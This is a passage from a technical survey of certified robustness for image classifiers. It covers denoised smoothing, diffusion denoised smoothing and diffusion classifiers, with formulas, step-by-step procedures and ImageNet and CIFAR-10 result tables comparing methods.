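Every method in the previous section trains the classifier to cope with noise. This is undesirable when the classifier is very large, and impossible when it belongs to someone else. Denoised smoothing keeps the classifier's weights fixed and puts a denoiser in front of it. The base classifier is then f(z) = C(D(z)), where z is a noisy copy of the image, D is the denoiser, and C is the ordinary classifier.

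Lecuyer and colleagues had already used a similar arrangement to bring PixelDP to ImageNet. They trained a small auto-encoder, a network that learns to reproduce its own input, containing a noise layer. They then put it in front of a pre-trained Inception-v3 and trained the two together for a few more steps, mainly to save computation. Salman and colleagues dropped the joint training in their 2020 work on denoised smoothing, so the classifier stayed exactly as published. They still had to decide how to train the denoiser.

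### Training a denoiser for a fixed classifier

On ImageNet, Salman and colleagues used DnCNN, a standard convolutional denoising network, and trained a separate one for each noise level. The usual loss for such a network is the mean squared error, the average of

‖D(x + noise) − x‖².

This loss treats all pixels alike, whether or not the classifier needs them to recognise the object. Their second loss, which they call the stability objective, measures the classification directly. Let y be the class that C assigns to the clean image x. The loss is then the average of

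−log C(D(x + noise))_y,

where C(·)_y is the probability that the classifier gives to class y. The gradient passes through the classifier on its way to the denoiser, but only the denoiser's weights change. The training images need no labels, because the classifier supplies them. Salman and colleagues also tried the true labels and got about the same results.

Training with the stability objective from the start took too much compute on ImageNet. Instead, the denoiser trained with the squared error for 5 epochs (about 9 hours on four GPUs) and then with the stability objective for 20 more (another 36 to 42 hours). The second stage raised certified accuracy at every noise level tested, even though the denoised images looked worse. For example, a denoised elephant at σ = 1.0 had strange artefacts that the squared-error denoiser didn't produce.

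The stability objective needs gradients from the classifier. A company has these for its own model, but its customers can only submit images and read the labels that come back. For this case, Salman and colleagues trained the denoiser against a surrogate, another classifier whose weights they had, and the result mostly carried over to the target classifier. To protect a ResNet-50 without using its gradients, they fine-tuned the denoiser with a ResNet-18 or a ResNet-34 as the surrogate, and both worked about equally well.

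The table gives certified accuracy on ImageNet, with the best noise level for each radius. All rows use a ResNet-50. The last row is for a later method, described below.

| Method | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 1.25 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier trained on noisy images | 62% | 52% | 45% | 39% | 34% | 29% |
| Ordinary classifier, no denoiser | 32% | 4% | 2% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Denoised smoothing without gradients | 48% | 31% | 19% | 12% | 7% | 4% |
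| Denoised smoothing with gradients | 50% | 33% | 20% | 14% | 11% | 6% |
| Lee's one-step denoiser | 56% | 41% | 30% | 24% | 17% | 11% |

At radius 0.5, the denoiser raised certified accuracy from 4% to 33%, and working without the classifier's gradients lowered this by only two points. But noise training certified 52%, and its relative lead grew with the radius. Salman and colleagues treated the noise-trained network as an upper limit for their method because noise training can adapt the whole classifier. That is reasonable when both methods use the same ResNet-50, but the limit no longer applies when the denoiser is placed in front of a much better classifier.

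They also tried the method on four commercial services, from Microsoft Azure, Google, Amazon and Clarifai, whose models they could not inspect. They took the highest-scoring label from each service as its prediction and certified 100 ImageNet images. With either kind of denoiser, the services performed better under noise than they did without one. Because queries cost money, they used only 100 noisy copies per image. At σ = 0.25 and the usual failure probability of 0.001, the certified radius is only about 0.375 even if all 100 copies get the same label, so the experiment showed that the method can work, but with small certificates.

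### Why the certificate holds for any denoiser and classifier

The guarantee holds even if nobody has analysed the denoiser, because Cohen and colleagues' theorem covers "any deterministic or random function" from images to classes. A denoiser followed by a classifier is such a function, so the radius σΦ⁻¹(p) applies to the pair just as it does to a single network. The function also includes any resizing or cropping between the two networks, and any randomness inside the denoiser, provided that it is drawn afresh for each noisy copy of the image.

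Lecuyer and colleagues used the corresponding fact from differential privacy, the post-processing property, under which no later computation on the noisy data can weaken the guarantee. They required the later layers to use only the noisy data, and the same condition applies here. A denoiser that also received the original image would void the certificate, because an attacker's changes could reach the classifier without added noise.

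Suppose an attacker knows the weights of both networks and finds a perturbation of length 0.5 that makes the denoiser paint the wrong animal into as many noisy copies as possible. If the correct class had a 99% share of the votes at σ = 0.25, the formula for the worst case gives it a share of at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.99) − 0.5/0.25) ≈ 63%

after the attack. The denoiser may pass the perturbation on or even amplify it, and the majority still stands.

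Some older defences also processed the image before classifying it. The processing was meant to remove the adversarial perturbation itself, and attackers broke these defences by finding perturbations that survived. In denoised smoothing, the smoothing theorem accounts for the adversarial perturbation, so the denoiser only has to remove Gaussian noise, whose distribution the defender chooses and can sample without limit during training.

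The denoiser and classifier determine how many images get a useful certificate. If the denoiser blurs away the object, the classifier's votes scatter across classes and the certified radius shrinks. If it consistently replaces the object with a different one, the certificate applies to a wrong label. Both errors lower certified accuracy, but the certificates remain valid.

Salman and colleagues stress that the guarantee applies to the new pipeline, not to the old classifier. More exactly, it applies to the majority vote over the pipeline's outputs. Running the same classifier directly on a photograph provides no such guarantee. The certificates also hold only for the particular denoiser and classifier used to compute them. If either changes, for instance because a commercial service updates its model without notice, the votes have to be collected and counted again.

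### One denoiser for all noise levels

Denoised smoothing removed the need to train a classifier for each noise level, but it still required a separate denoiser for each. *Provable Defense by Denoised Smoothing with Learned Score Function* (Lee, 2021), a short workshop paper, replaced these denoisers with a single network taken from image generation. Carlini and colleagues credit the paper as the first to study the connection between randomized smoothing and diffusion models.

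Its denoiser follows from a classical result. Let y be a noisy image and p_σ(y) the probability density of noisy images at noise level σ. The guess with the smallest expected squared error is the average of all clean images that could have produced y, weighted by how probable each one is given y. For Gaussian noise, differentiating p_σ gives

gradient of p_σ(y) = p_σ(y) × (average clean image given y − y) / σ².

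Dividing by p_σ(y) and rearranging gives the best denoiser:

D(y) = y + σ² × gradient of log p_σ(y).

The gradient of the log density is called the score function. It points toward more common images, so the formula moves the noisy picture toward ordinary-looking photographs. Nobody can write down p_σ for photographs, but a network can learn its score from examples. Lee trained a single network on 20 noise levels between 0.05 and 1.0 and found that it denoised better for this purpose than networks trained on one level each.

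With the same pre-trained ResNet-50 that Salman and colleagues had used, the score network certified 41% of ImageNet images at radius 0.5 and 24% at radius 1.0, compared with 33% and 14% for their denoiser. It did better even though it was a general-purpose denoiser trained without a classifier, while theirs was built for the task. Certified accuracy was still well below that of classifiers trained on noisy images. Lee also compared four classifiers behind the same denoiser and found that more accurate classifiers gave higher certified accuracy. By 2022, much better denoisers and classifiers were free to download.

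### Diffusion denoised smoothing step by step

Carlini and colleagues combined a pre-trained denoiser with a pre-trained classifier in a method called diffusion denoised smoothing (DDS). They say it requires no new technical ideas, and the algorithm fits in under 15 lines of code. The work appeared in 2022, and they presented it at ICLR in 2023.

In training, a diffusion model receives noisy images of the form

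x_t = √α_t × x + √(1 − α_t) × noise,

where the noise has standard deviation 1 and t is the timestep, a position on a fixed schedule. The number α_t gives the share of the original picture that is left, measured as variance. It starts near 1 and falls toward 0 as t increases. (It has nothing to do with the failure probability α = 0.001 of the certificate, which has no subscript.) The network takes x_t and t as inputs and predicts the noise, which is equivalent to predicting the clean image.

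Generating a picture takes hundreds of these predictions, one per timestep. DDS starts from a real photograph with a known amount of noise and needs only one. For each image it proceeds as follows:

1. Find the timestep t at which σ² = (1 − α_t)/α_t.
2. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the image.
3. Multiply the noisy image by √α_t.
4. Run the diffusion model once at timestep t to estimate the clean image.
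5. Classify the estimate with an off-the-shelf classifier and record the class.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 with fresh noise, count the votes and compute the radius as in ordinary randomized smoothing.

The first and third steps are there because the two methods add noise differently. Randomized smoothing leaves the image at full strength and puts noise on top. A diffusion model's training images get fainter as the noise grows. Multiplying the smoothed image by √α_t makes it as faint as the model expects, and it also shrinks the variance of the noise from σ² to α_t × σ². The model expects a variance of 1 − α_t. Setting the two equal gives the condition in step 1, which can also be written as

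α_t = 1/(1 + σ²).

One conversion is easy to miss. The certificates in this field assume pixel values between 0 and 1, but the diffusion model works with values between −1 and 1. That range is twice as wide, so every distance doubles, including the standard deviation of the noise. The σ in the formula has to be the doubled one:

| σ for pixels in [0, 1] | σ for pixels in [−1, 1] | α_t | Image scaled by √α_t | Noise after scaling, √(1 − α_t) |
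|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.89 | 0.45 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 1.0 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.89 |

For example, when σ = 0.5, the doubled value is 1, and α_t = 1/(1 + 1²) = 0.5. Without the doubling, α_t would be 0.8, the setting for half as much noise, and the model would leave much of the noise in the picture.

The timestep with the required α_t depends on the model's schedule. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a cosine schedule, which, apart from a small offset, sets α_t = cos²(πt/2T), where T is the last timestep. The three noise levels then lie about 30%, 50% and 70% of the way along. Timesteps are whole numbers and rarely match exactly, so in practice one takes the nearest, as *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* states. The mismatch gives the denoiser a slightly wrong description of its input, but it can't affect the validity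 of the certificate, which depends on the noise actually added to the image.

In step 4, the network returns a prediction of the noise, and the estimate of the clean image follows by solving the training equation for x:

estimate = (x_t − √(1 − α_t) × predicted noise) / √α_t.

For example, a pixel with brightness 0.7 has a value of 0.4 on the model's scale. With σ = 0.5, if the random noise adds 0.6, the value becomes 1.0, and scaling by 0.71 reduces it to 0.71. If the network predicts noise of 0.5 instead of the true 0.6, the estimate of the original value is (0.71 − 0.71 × 0.5)/0.71 = 0.5. This is a brightness of 0.75, which is 0.05 too high.

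The scaling cancels out of this calculation, so the estimate equals the unscaled noisy image minus σ times the predicted noise. This is Lee's formula with the score written as −(predicted noise)/σ. DDS and Lee's one-step denoiser therefore compute the same kind of estimate with different networks. Because the estimate is an average over plausible originals, it tends to look blurry. Running the model's full chain of steps gives sharper pictures, but Carlini and colleagues found that classifiers recognised them less well.

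The last step is to convert the certified radius back from the model's scale. Noise of σ = 0.5 is 1 on that scale, so a unanimous vote of 10,000 copies gives a radius of about 3.2 × 1 = 3.2. Halving this gives 1.6, the same radius that a unanimous vote would give any other base classifier at that noise level.

### The ImageNet results of 2022

For ImageNet, Carlini and colleagues used a 552-million-parameter diffusion model that Dhariwal and Nichol had published in 2021. The model is class-unconditional, so it doesn't need the label that the classifier is trying to predict. The classifier was BEiT large, with 305 million parameters and 88.6% clean accuracy. They changed no weights in either network. They drew 10,000 noisy copies of each image. They certified 1,000 randomly selected test images, so the standard error of the percentages is at most about 1.6 points. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised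 Smoothing* (2025) still used an unconditional diffusion model by Dhariwal and Nichol with BEiT large for its ImageNet tests, and *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) also built its base classifiers from a diffusion denoiser and a classifier.

| Noise level σ | Clean accuracy | Certified at 0.5 | At 1.0 | At 1.5 | At 2.0 | At 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 82.8% | 71.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
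| 0.50 | 77.1% | 67.8% | 54.3% | 38.1% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.00 | 60.0% | 50.0% | 42.0% | 35.5% | 29.5% | 13.1% |

At σ = 0.25, smoothing and denoising together lowered BEiT's clean accuracy by about six points. The ResNet-50 that Cohen and colleagues trained on noise had 67% clean accuracy at this noise level, and DDS certified a larger share of images than that at radius 0.5.

σ = 0.5 looks like the best compromise for anyone who has to choose a single row. Its clean accuracy is 5.7 points lower than at σ = 0.25, and its certified accuracy at radius 0.5 is 3.3 points lower, but it certifies more than half of all images at radius 1.0, where σ = 0.25 can certify none. Raising σ from 0.5 to 1.0 lowers clean accuracy by another 17 points and certified accuracy at radius 0.5 by almost 18.

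Carlini and colleagues compared their best result at each radius with the best published results of the time. The strongest competing methods, besides the training methods in the previous section, were two ways of combining several noise-trained networks, which they list as Boosting (by Horváth and colleagues) and DRT (by Yang and colleagues).

| Method | Certified at 0.5 | At 1.0 | At 1.5 | At 2.0 | At 3.0 |
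|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise augmentation | 49% | 37% | 29% | 19% | 12% |
| MACER | 57% | 43% | 31% | 25% | 14% |
| Boosting | 57% | 44.6% | 38.4% | 28.6% | 21.2% |
| DRT | 46.8% | 44.4% | 39.8% | 30.4% | 23.4% |
| Denoised smoothing, 2020 | 33% | 14% | 6% | – | – |
| Lee's one-step denoiser | 41% | 24% | 11% | – | – |
| DDS | 71.1% | 54.3% | 38.1% | 29.5% | 13.1% |

DDS led by 14 points in certified accuracy at radius 0.5 and by nearly 10 at radius 1.0. These margins are large compared with earlier progress, since better losses and ensembles had raised certified accuracy at radius 0.5 only from 49% in 2019 to 57% by 2022.

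Part of the margin also comes from extra data, because BEiT's pre-training used more images than ImageNet contains and none of the noise-trained models it was compared with had extra data.

At radii 1.5 and 2.0, no method was clearly best. Carlini and colleagues write that DDS outperforms noise-trained models up to radius 2.0, but in their table DRT leads by 1.7 points at 1.5 and 0.9 at 2.0, both within the sampling error. They also claim in their abstract a 30-point gain over denoised smoothing at radius 0.5. That figure matches a baseline of 41%, Lee's result; over the original 33%, the gain is 38 points.

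At radius 3.0, DDS certified only 13.1% of images, 10 points fewer than DRT and barely more than plain noise augmentation. (The paper's text gives the deficit as 7 points, which is consistent with a comparison to SmoothAdv and SmoothMix, at 20% each.) *DiffSmooth* (2023) also notes that the certified accuracy of DDS on ImageNet drops quickly from radius 2.0 onward.

Under heavy noise, DDS recognised more images than DRT but was far less consistent on those it recognised. At σ = 1.0, DDS classified 60% of images correctly, and about a fifth of those were certified at radius 3.0. The DRT model with the best result at that radius classified only 49.8% correctly, but nearly half of those were certified. Carlini and colleagues suspect that diffusion models "hallucinate" when the noise is very strong, filling in features of a different class. An occasional hallucination hardly matters for a small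 radius, but certifying a radius of 3.0 at σ = 1.0 requires the correct class to have a probability of at least 99.87%.

Some of the deficit at radius 3.0 may also come from the smaller sample rather than the denoiser. With 10,000 copies, an image can have at most three votes for other classes and still reach that radius, whereas the 100,000 copies that Cohen and colleagues used allow about 100, or three times the rate.

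## How much of the gain comes from pre-training

The 14-point lead of DDS on ImageNet at radius 0.5 is the combined effect of several changes. The earlier best of 57% came from ResNet-50 networks trained on noisy ImageNet photographs, with no denoiser and no other images. DDS added a large denoiser and replaced the 26-million-parameter ResNet-50 with the 305-million-parameter BEiT large, which was pre-trained on ImageNet-22K (another name for ImageNet-21k). According to *DiffSmooth*, the BEiT model also takes 512 × 512 pixel inputs instead of the usual 224 × 224.

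The earlier denoised smoothing methods are more similar to DDS, but their classifiers were weaker. Salman and colleagues used ResNets with 18, 34 or 50 layers for their main ImageNet tests. DDS differs from these methods in its denoiser and in its classifier's size, design and training data.

| Method | Denoiser | Classifier | Classifier's training images | Certified at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
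| MACER | none | ResNet-50, trained on noise | ImageNet | 57% |
| Denoised smoothing, 2020 | DnCNN, one per noise level | ResNet-50, unmodified | ImageNet | 33% |
| Lee's one-step denoiser | score network, 20 noise levels | ResNet-50, unmodified | ImageNet | 41% |
| DDS | diffusion model | BEiT large, unmodified | ImageNet-22K and ImageNet | 71.1% |

The diffusion model itself learned from ImageNet alone, so all the extra data in DDS entered through the classifier.

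### Exchanging the parts on ImageNet

Two later papers make it possible to separate the denoiser's effect from the classifier's. *DiffSmooth* reports a run of DDS with a ResNet-50 in place of BEiT. It also reports a run without a denoiser, in which BEiT large classifies noisy images directly after 30 epochs of fine-tuning on noisy ImageNet photographs. *Multi-scale Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2023) uses the same denoiser as DDS with a third classifier, ViT-B/16. This vision transformer has 87 million parameters and was pre-trained with CLIP, a method for matching images with their captions. After fine-tuning on ordinary ImageNet photographs, it has 85.2% clean accuracy without smoothing.

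| Classifier | How it handles noise | Clean accuracy | Certified at 0.5 | At 1.0 | At 1.5 | At 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | trained on noise | 66.4% | 48.6% | 37.0% | 25.4% | 18.4% |
| ResNet-50 | diffusion denoiser | 67.4% | 49.0% | 33.0% | 22.2% | 17.4% |
| ViT-B/16 with CLIP | diffusion denoiser | 78.8% | 61.4% | 38.6% | 23.6% | 12.6% |
| BEiT large | trained on noise | 82.0% | 70.2% | 51.8% | 38.4% | 32.0% |
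| BEiT large | diffusion denoiser | 82.8% | 71.1% | 54.3% | 38.1% | 29.5% |

At radius 0.5, replacing the ResNet-50 with BEiT adds about 22 points of certified accuracy, with or without a denoiser. Replacing noise training with a denoiser adds less than one point for either classifier. The tests used 500 or 1,000 images, which gives a standard error of up to two points, so the denoiser's effect is indistinguishable from zero. With a ResNet-50, DDS scores 8 points lower than MACER, so its 14-point lead depends entirely on the stronger classifier.

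The denoiser is still useful because it lets BEiT reach 71.1% without further training, whereas the noise-trained BEiT needs a separate fine-tuning run for each noise level. Better denoisers also raised certified accuracy in the narrower comparison with earlier denoised smoothing. With a ResNet-50 classifier, accuracy rose from 33% with DnCNN to 41% with Lee's score network and 49% with the diffusion model. On these figures, the denoiser accounts for about 16 of the 38 points between the original denoised smoothing and DDS, and the classifier for the other 22. The split is approximate because each group certified its own selection of test images.

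The reason BEiT is the better classifier is less clear. Input resolution can't explain its lead, because the noise-trained BEiT ran at 224 × 224 pixels, like the ResNet-50, and was still about 22 points ahead at radius 0.5. But the two models also differ in size, architecture and training data, and the table doesn't separate the effects of these differences. The CLIP-trained transformer shows that extra data alone is not enough. CLIP's original training set contained about 400 million captioned images, compared with roughly 14 million images in ImageNet-22K, but this classifier's certified accuracy was 10 points lower than BEiT's at radius 0.5 and 16 points lower at radius 1.0. Without smoothing, their accuracies differ by only 3.4 points. At radius 2.0, the CLIP-trained transformer also did worse than the ResNet-50, which had no extra data.

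Size may be part of the explanation. DDS certified 61.0% at radius 0.5 with Lei and colleagues' classifier, which has about 90 million parameters. The result was almost the same with the CLIP-trained transformer, which is similar in size, although the two classifiers differ by nearly four points in ordinary accuracy. But two cases are not much evidence, and at radius 2.0 Lei and colleagues' classifier was well ahead, with 21.2% against 12.6%.

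The share of the 22 points that comes from pre-training data is unknown. Pre-training one copy of an architecture on ImageNet and another on a larger dataset, then certifying both behind the same denoiser, would settle the question. No such ImageNet experiment seems to have been published, nor one that changes only the classifier's size over a comparable range.

### Pre-training and fine-tuning as substitutes

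Carlini and colleagues studied the role of extra data on CIFAR-10. They paired one diffusion model, trained only on CIFAR-10, with two classifiers. The first was a Wide-ResNet with 36 million parameters, trained only on CIFAR-10 to 95.2% clean accuracy. The second was a vision transformer pre-trained on ImageNet-21k, with 87 million parameters and 97.9% clean accuracy. They tested each classifier before and after fine-tuning it on CIFAR-10 training images that they had noised and then denoised.

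| Classifier behind the denoiser | Clean accuracy, σ = 0.25 | Certified at 0.25 | At 0.5 | At 0.75 | At 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide-ResNet, no extra data | 83.8% | 70.6% | 55.7% | 40.0% | 26.1% |
| Pre-trained transformer | 88.1% | 76.7% | 63.0% | 45.3% | 32.1% |
| Wide-ResNet, fine-tuned | 85.9% | 76.7% | 63.8% | 49.5% | 36.4% |
| Pre-trained transformer, fine-tuned | 91.2% | 79.3% | 65.5% | 48.7% | 35.5% |

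At radius 0.5, switching to the pre-trained transformer adds 7.3 points, and fine-tuning the Wide-ResNet adds 8.1. If these gains were independent, doing both would add 15.4 points. It adds 9.8. Put differently, the transformer's lead shrinks from 7.3 points to 1.7 once both classifiers have seen denoised images. At radius 1.0 the lead disappears, and the fine-tuned model without extra data certifies 36.4% against 35.5%. (The test covers all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, but a difference of 0.9 points is still too small to show that extra data does harm.)

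For certified accuracy, pre-training and fine-tuning are largely substitutes. This may be because both help the classifier handle denoised images, which differ from ordinary photographs mostly by being blurrier. Carlini and colleagues attribute the transformer's advantage to its greater tolerance of that difference. Fine-tuning addresses the same problem directly by training the classifier on denoised images, after which a general tolerance for unfamiliar images adds little.

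The substitution is less complete for clean accuracy. After fine-tuning at σ = 0.5, the transformer classifies 81.5% of unperturbed images correctly, compared with 74.5% for the Wide-ResNet, but the Wide-ResNet certifies slightly more images at radius 1.0. The vote is apparently close on the additional images that the transformer gets right, so their certified radii are small.

*Confidence-aware Denoised Fine-tuning of Off-the-shelf Models for Certified Robustness* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar result for two models that differ more in size. They applied their own fine-tuning method to a ResNet-110 with 1.7 million parameters and to a pre-trained transformer with 50 times as many. At σ = 0.5, the ResNet certified 53.9% of CIFAR-10 images at radius 0.5 and 38.3% at radius 1.0, compared with 57.2% and 40.3% for the transformer.

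The CIFAR-10 ablation has a milder form of the flaw in the ImageNet comparisons. The transformer is more than twice as large as the Wide-ResNet and has a different architecture, so the 7.3 points don't come from data alone. The ablation does show that DDS can succeed without extra data if its classifier is fine-tuned. The fine-tuned Wide-ResNet beats the best result from noise training without extra data at radius 0.5 (63.8% against 60.4%), but does worse at radius 1.0 (36.4% against 39.8%).

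It is an open question whether fine-tuning can replace extra data to the same extent on ImageNet. Jang and colleagues fine-tuned a transformer with 87 million parameters and reached 71.9% at radius 0.5, about the same as the much larger BEiT without fine-tuning. This suggests that fine-tuning can make up for a smaller model. But their transformer had been pre-trained on about two billion captioned images, so the result doesn't show whether fine-tuning can also make up for less data.

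### What makes a diffusion model a good denoiser

Diffusion models might do better than purpose-built denoisers simply because they are larger, but Carlini and colleagues found another reason in how they are trained. Lee had already seen a benefit from training on 20 noise levels instead of one, and a diffusion model learns to remove noise at every level, from almost none to enough to obscure the picture completely.

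To isolate the effect of this wider training, Carlini and colleagues trained seven diffusion models on CIFAR-10 with different ranges of noise. They then added noise to test images, denoised them in one step and measured how many the pre-trained transformer classified correctly. The table gives the main results, with the first row combining three models that were each trained on a single noise level and tested on that same level.

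| Noise during the denoiser's training | Accuracy at σ = 0.25 | At σ = 0.5 | At σ = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the level tested | 79.0% | 60.1% | 35.5% |
| Three levels: 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0 | 81.6% | 68.1% | 43.0% |
| All levels from 0 to 1.0 | 84.0% | 71.6% | 46.0% |
| Full diffusion range | 85.5% | 72.3% | 44.8% |

At σ = 0.5, training the denoiser on two other noise levels as well raised accuracy by 8 points over training it only at 0.5, and training it on the full range raised accuracy by 12. At σ = 1.0, a model trained on levels up to 1.0 did slightly better than the standard diffusion model, so training on higher noise levels did not help there.

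These figures are accuracies on single denoised images, not certified accuracies, but each image's certificate depends on exactly this accuracy for that image. The improvement required no additional photographs, so it comes from the broad training task used in pre-training rather than from a larger dataset.

A better way of using the diffusion model can also substitute for a pre-trained classifier. The standard chain of denoising steps adds fresh noise at every step, and Carlini and colleagues think this is why it does worse than one-shot denoising. They also tried an 18-step deterministic sampler, which adds none. At σ = 1.0 it raised accuracy on denoised images from 35.8% to 53.8% for the Wide-ResNet and from 50.8% to 54.0% for the transformer, nearly eliminating the transformer's 15-point advantage. This fits the fine-tuning result: if the denoised images look enough like real ones, the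 classifier no longer has to handle odd images well. But the sampler has to run the diffusion model 35 times, instead of once, for each of the thousands of copies that a certificate needs.

*Adversarial Robustification via Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) also reports that the quality of the denoised images strongly affects certified accuracy on ImageNet. Its denoiser is a super-resolution diffusion model, built to sharpen small pictures. Adjusting the timestep given to this model produced clearer images and made it usable for denoised smoothing.

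A good denoiser has no large advantage over good noise training when both use the same classifier. *Multi-scale Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* compares them on CIFAR-10 with a ViT-B/16. At σ = 0.25 and radius 0.5, DDS certified 59.8% of images. The two methods without a denoiser, noise augmentation and consistency regularization, certified 55.3% and 60.7%, respectively.

### Letting the diffusion model classify

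If the denoiser learns so much about images, a separate classifier may be unnecessary. In *Diffusion Models are Certifiably Robust Classifiers*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024) removed it and used the diffusion model both to denoise and to classify. This also eliminates the uncertainty about how much of the gain comes from the classifier's pre-training.

Their method needs a class-conditional diffusion model, which takes a class label as an additional input. Suppose someone adds noise to a picture of a dog. The model should reconstruct the picture more accurately with the label "dog" than with the label "truck". A diffusion classifier tries every label and picks the one with the smallest reconstruction error. For a clean image x and a label y, the error is

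error(y) = Σₜ wₜ × average of ‖h(x + σₜ × noise, σₜ, y) − x‖²,

where h is the model's estimate of the clean image, the sum runs over the noise levels σₜ, and wₜ is a weight for each level.

The error has a probabilistic meaning. Apart from a constant, −error(y) is a lower bound on log p(x | y), the log-likelihood of the image under the model for class y. Diffusion models train by raising this bound. If all classes are equally common, Bayes' theorem makes the probability of a class proportional to the likelihood of the image given that class. The classifier substitutes the bound for the likelihood and computes

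p(y | x) ≈ exp(−error(y)) / Σₖ exp(−error(k)),

with the sum over all classes k. (In practice it also divides the errors by the number of pixel values and noise levels.)

Because the formula averages over noise, its output cannot change abruptly. Chen and colleagues derived a Lipschitz bound from this, but the bound can never certify a radius above 0.39, and the average radius it gave in their tests was 0.156. For larger radii they turned to randomized smoothing. That created a new difficulty, since the base classifier then receives an image z that is already noisy, and the clean x in the error formula is unknown. Their best version handles each noisy copy as follows:

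1. Estimate the clean image from z in one step, as DDS does.
2. Add more noise to z, to reach a higher noise level.
3. For each class, estimate the clean image from this noisier version with the class label as input.
4. Measure the squared distance between the estimates from steps 1 and 3, and add up the weighted distances over many noise levels.
5. Vote for the class with the smallest total.

Without extra data, the method certified 82.2% of 512 CIFAR-10 test images at radius 0.25, 70.7% at 0.5, 54.5% at 0.75 and 38.2% at 1.0. At radius 0.5, it scored 7 points higher than DDS with the fine-tuned Wide-ResNet and 5 points higher than DDS with the fine-tuned, pre-trained transformer. At radius 1.0, its lead is within the sampling error of about two points. The method also used a newer diffusion model than DDS, so its way of classifying may not account for all of the improvement. Still, the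 results show that high certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 doesn't require extra images.

But they take much less compute than the alternative. Certifying one image with 10,000 noisy copies, 1,000 noise levels and 10 classes takes about 100 million runs of the diffusion model. The paper gives a billion, which would be right for 100,000 copies. DDS needed 100,000 runs per CIFAR-10 image.

ImageNet has 1,000 classes instead of 10, which makes applying the method directly infeasible. Chen and colleagues reduced the work in two ways. They reused the same noisy images for every class, so chance differences in the noise affect all classes alike and far fewer noise levels are needed. They also ruled out most classes with a quick first pass and compared only the remaining candidates carefully. They report that this reduced the work on ImageNet a thousandfold, but they could still use only 1,000 noisy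 copies per image. With that many copies, a unanimous vote certifies a radius of about 2.5σ instead of 3.2σ.

The researchers ran the ImageNet test at 64 × 64 pixels because they had no class-conditional model for 256 × 256, so the results are not comparable with the usual ImageNet figures. By the averaging argument of Cohen and colleagues, a radius of 0.5 at 64 × 64 corresponds to a radius of 2.0 at 256 × 256, so certifying the same radius is much harder at the lower resolution.

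At this resolution, the diffusion classifier certified 38.3% of images at radius 0.5 and 32.8% at radius 1.0. The best noise-trained network in the comparison, which used consistency regularization, certified 31.5% and 16.6%. DDS with a small convolutional classifier and no extra data certified 30.7% at radius 0.5. Without a large pre-trained classifier, DDS did no better than noise training, as was also the case with the ResNet-50 at full resolution. The diffusion classifier outperformed both methods without extra data, but it is far larger than the small classifiers, so this comparison also leaves the effect of size unresolved.

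## Correcting the errors that denoising introduces

In DDS, the classifier never sees the original photograph. It sees the diffusion model's estimate, which always differs a little from the original. In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia and colleagues write this difference as a formula. Putting the noisy image into the one-shot estimate gives

estimate = x + σ × (actual noise − predicted noise),

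where x is the original image and the noise has standard deviation 1. (σ is again the doubled value, for pixels between −1 and 1.) If the model predicted the noise perfectly, the estimate would equal x. Any mistake stays in the picture, and a mistake of a given size changes the picture four times as much at σ = 1.0 as at σ = 0.25. On 3,000 CIFAR-10 images, Hedayatnia and colleagues found that denoised images moved further from the originals as σ grew, both in ℓ2 norm and on a standard measure of perceptual similarity.

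### Blur and invented content

The one-shot estimate averages over plausible originals, so its errors depend on how much those originals differ. Under light noise, they show the same object and differ only in fine detail, so averaging removes textures such as fur and bark but leaves the object recognisable. A classifier trained only on sharp photographs may still misclassify the result.

Under heavy noise, the same noisy image could plausibly have come from originals that show different objects, which leads the denoiser to hallucinate. Carlini and colleagues suspected that this hallucination caused the weak results of DDS at radius 3.0. Jang and colleagues show ImageNet photographs at σ = 1.0 in which one-shot denoising has corrupted the part of the picture that the label refers to.

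A classifier can learn to handle blurred images, but it can't reliably recognize an object that the denoiser has removed, and training it on images with the object missing may teach it the wrong features. Blurring and removal are hard to tell apart automatically because both lead to a wrong label.

### Why a longer denoising chain can do worse

Running the full chain of denoising steps reduces blur, but classifiers recognise the sharper pictures less well. At each step, the model estimates the clean image, mixes the estimate with the current noisy image and adds a little fresh noise. The result is a slightly less noisy image, which goes into the next step.

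In the examples that Carlini and colleagues show for σ = 1.0, one-shot denoising stays mostly faithful to the original image, while the full denoising chain adds realistic details missing from the original. They give no table of accuracies for this comparison.

The chain loses information to the fresh noise, and it also has to fill in the missing detail in one particular way. Carlini and colleagues say that filling in this detail shifts part of the classification task onto the denoiser.

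For example, suppose a noisy copy of a dog photograph is 70% likely to come from a dog and 30% likely to come from a cat. An ideal full chain would produce a sharp dog in 70% of its runs and a sharp cat in the rest, and the classifier would label each correctly. If all noisy copies of the photograph were like this, "dog" would get 70% of the votes, giving a certified radius of only 0.52σ. One-shot denoising always returns the same blend of the two for a given noisy copy, so the votes would all be right if the classifier labels such blends as dogs and all wrong if it labels them as cats.

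Randomness is therefore part of the problem. Carlini and colleagues avoided it on CIFAR-10 by trying a deterministic sampler, which raised the Wide-ResNet's accuracy on denoised images from 64.0% to 73.0% at σ = 0.5 and from 81.3% to 85.0% at σ = 0.25. The pre-trained transformer gained only 1.5 and 1.2 points, respectively.

Carlini and colleagues didn't compute certificates with the sampler. It runs the diffusion model 35 times per noisy copy, so certifying one image with 10,000 copies would take 350,000 runs.

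### Voting over several reconstructions

*DensePure* (2022) keeps the random chain but doesn't rely on a single run of it. For each noisy copy, the method works as follows:

1. Scale the copy and find the starting timestep, as in DDS.
2. Run the reverse process from there to a finished image, with fresh noise along the way.
3. Classify the finished image.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several times with different random noise, and return the most frequent class.

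This class then counts as one vote in the ordinary smoothing procedure. The certificate still holds because the inner vote is part of the base classifier. Neither network needs training.

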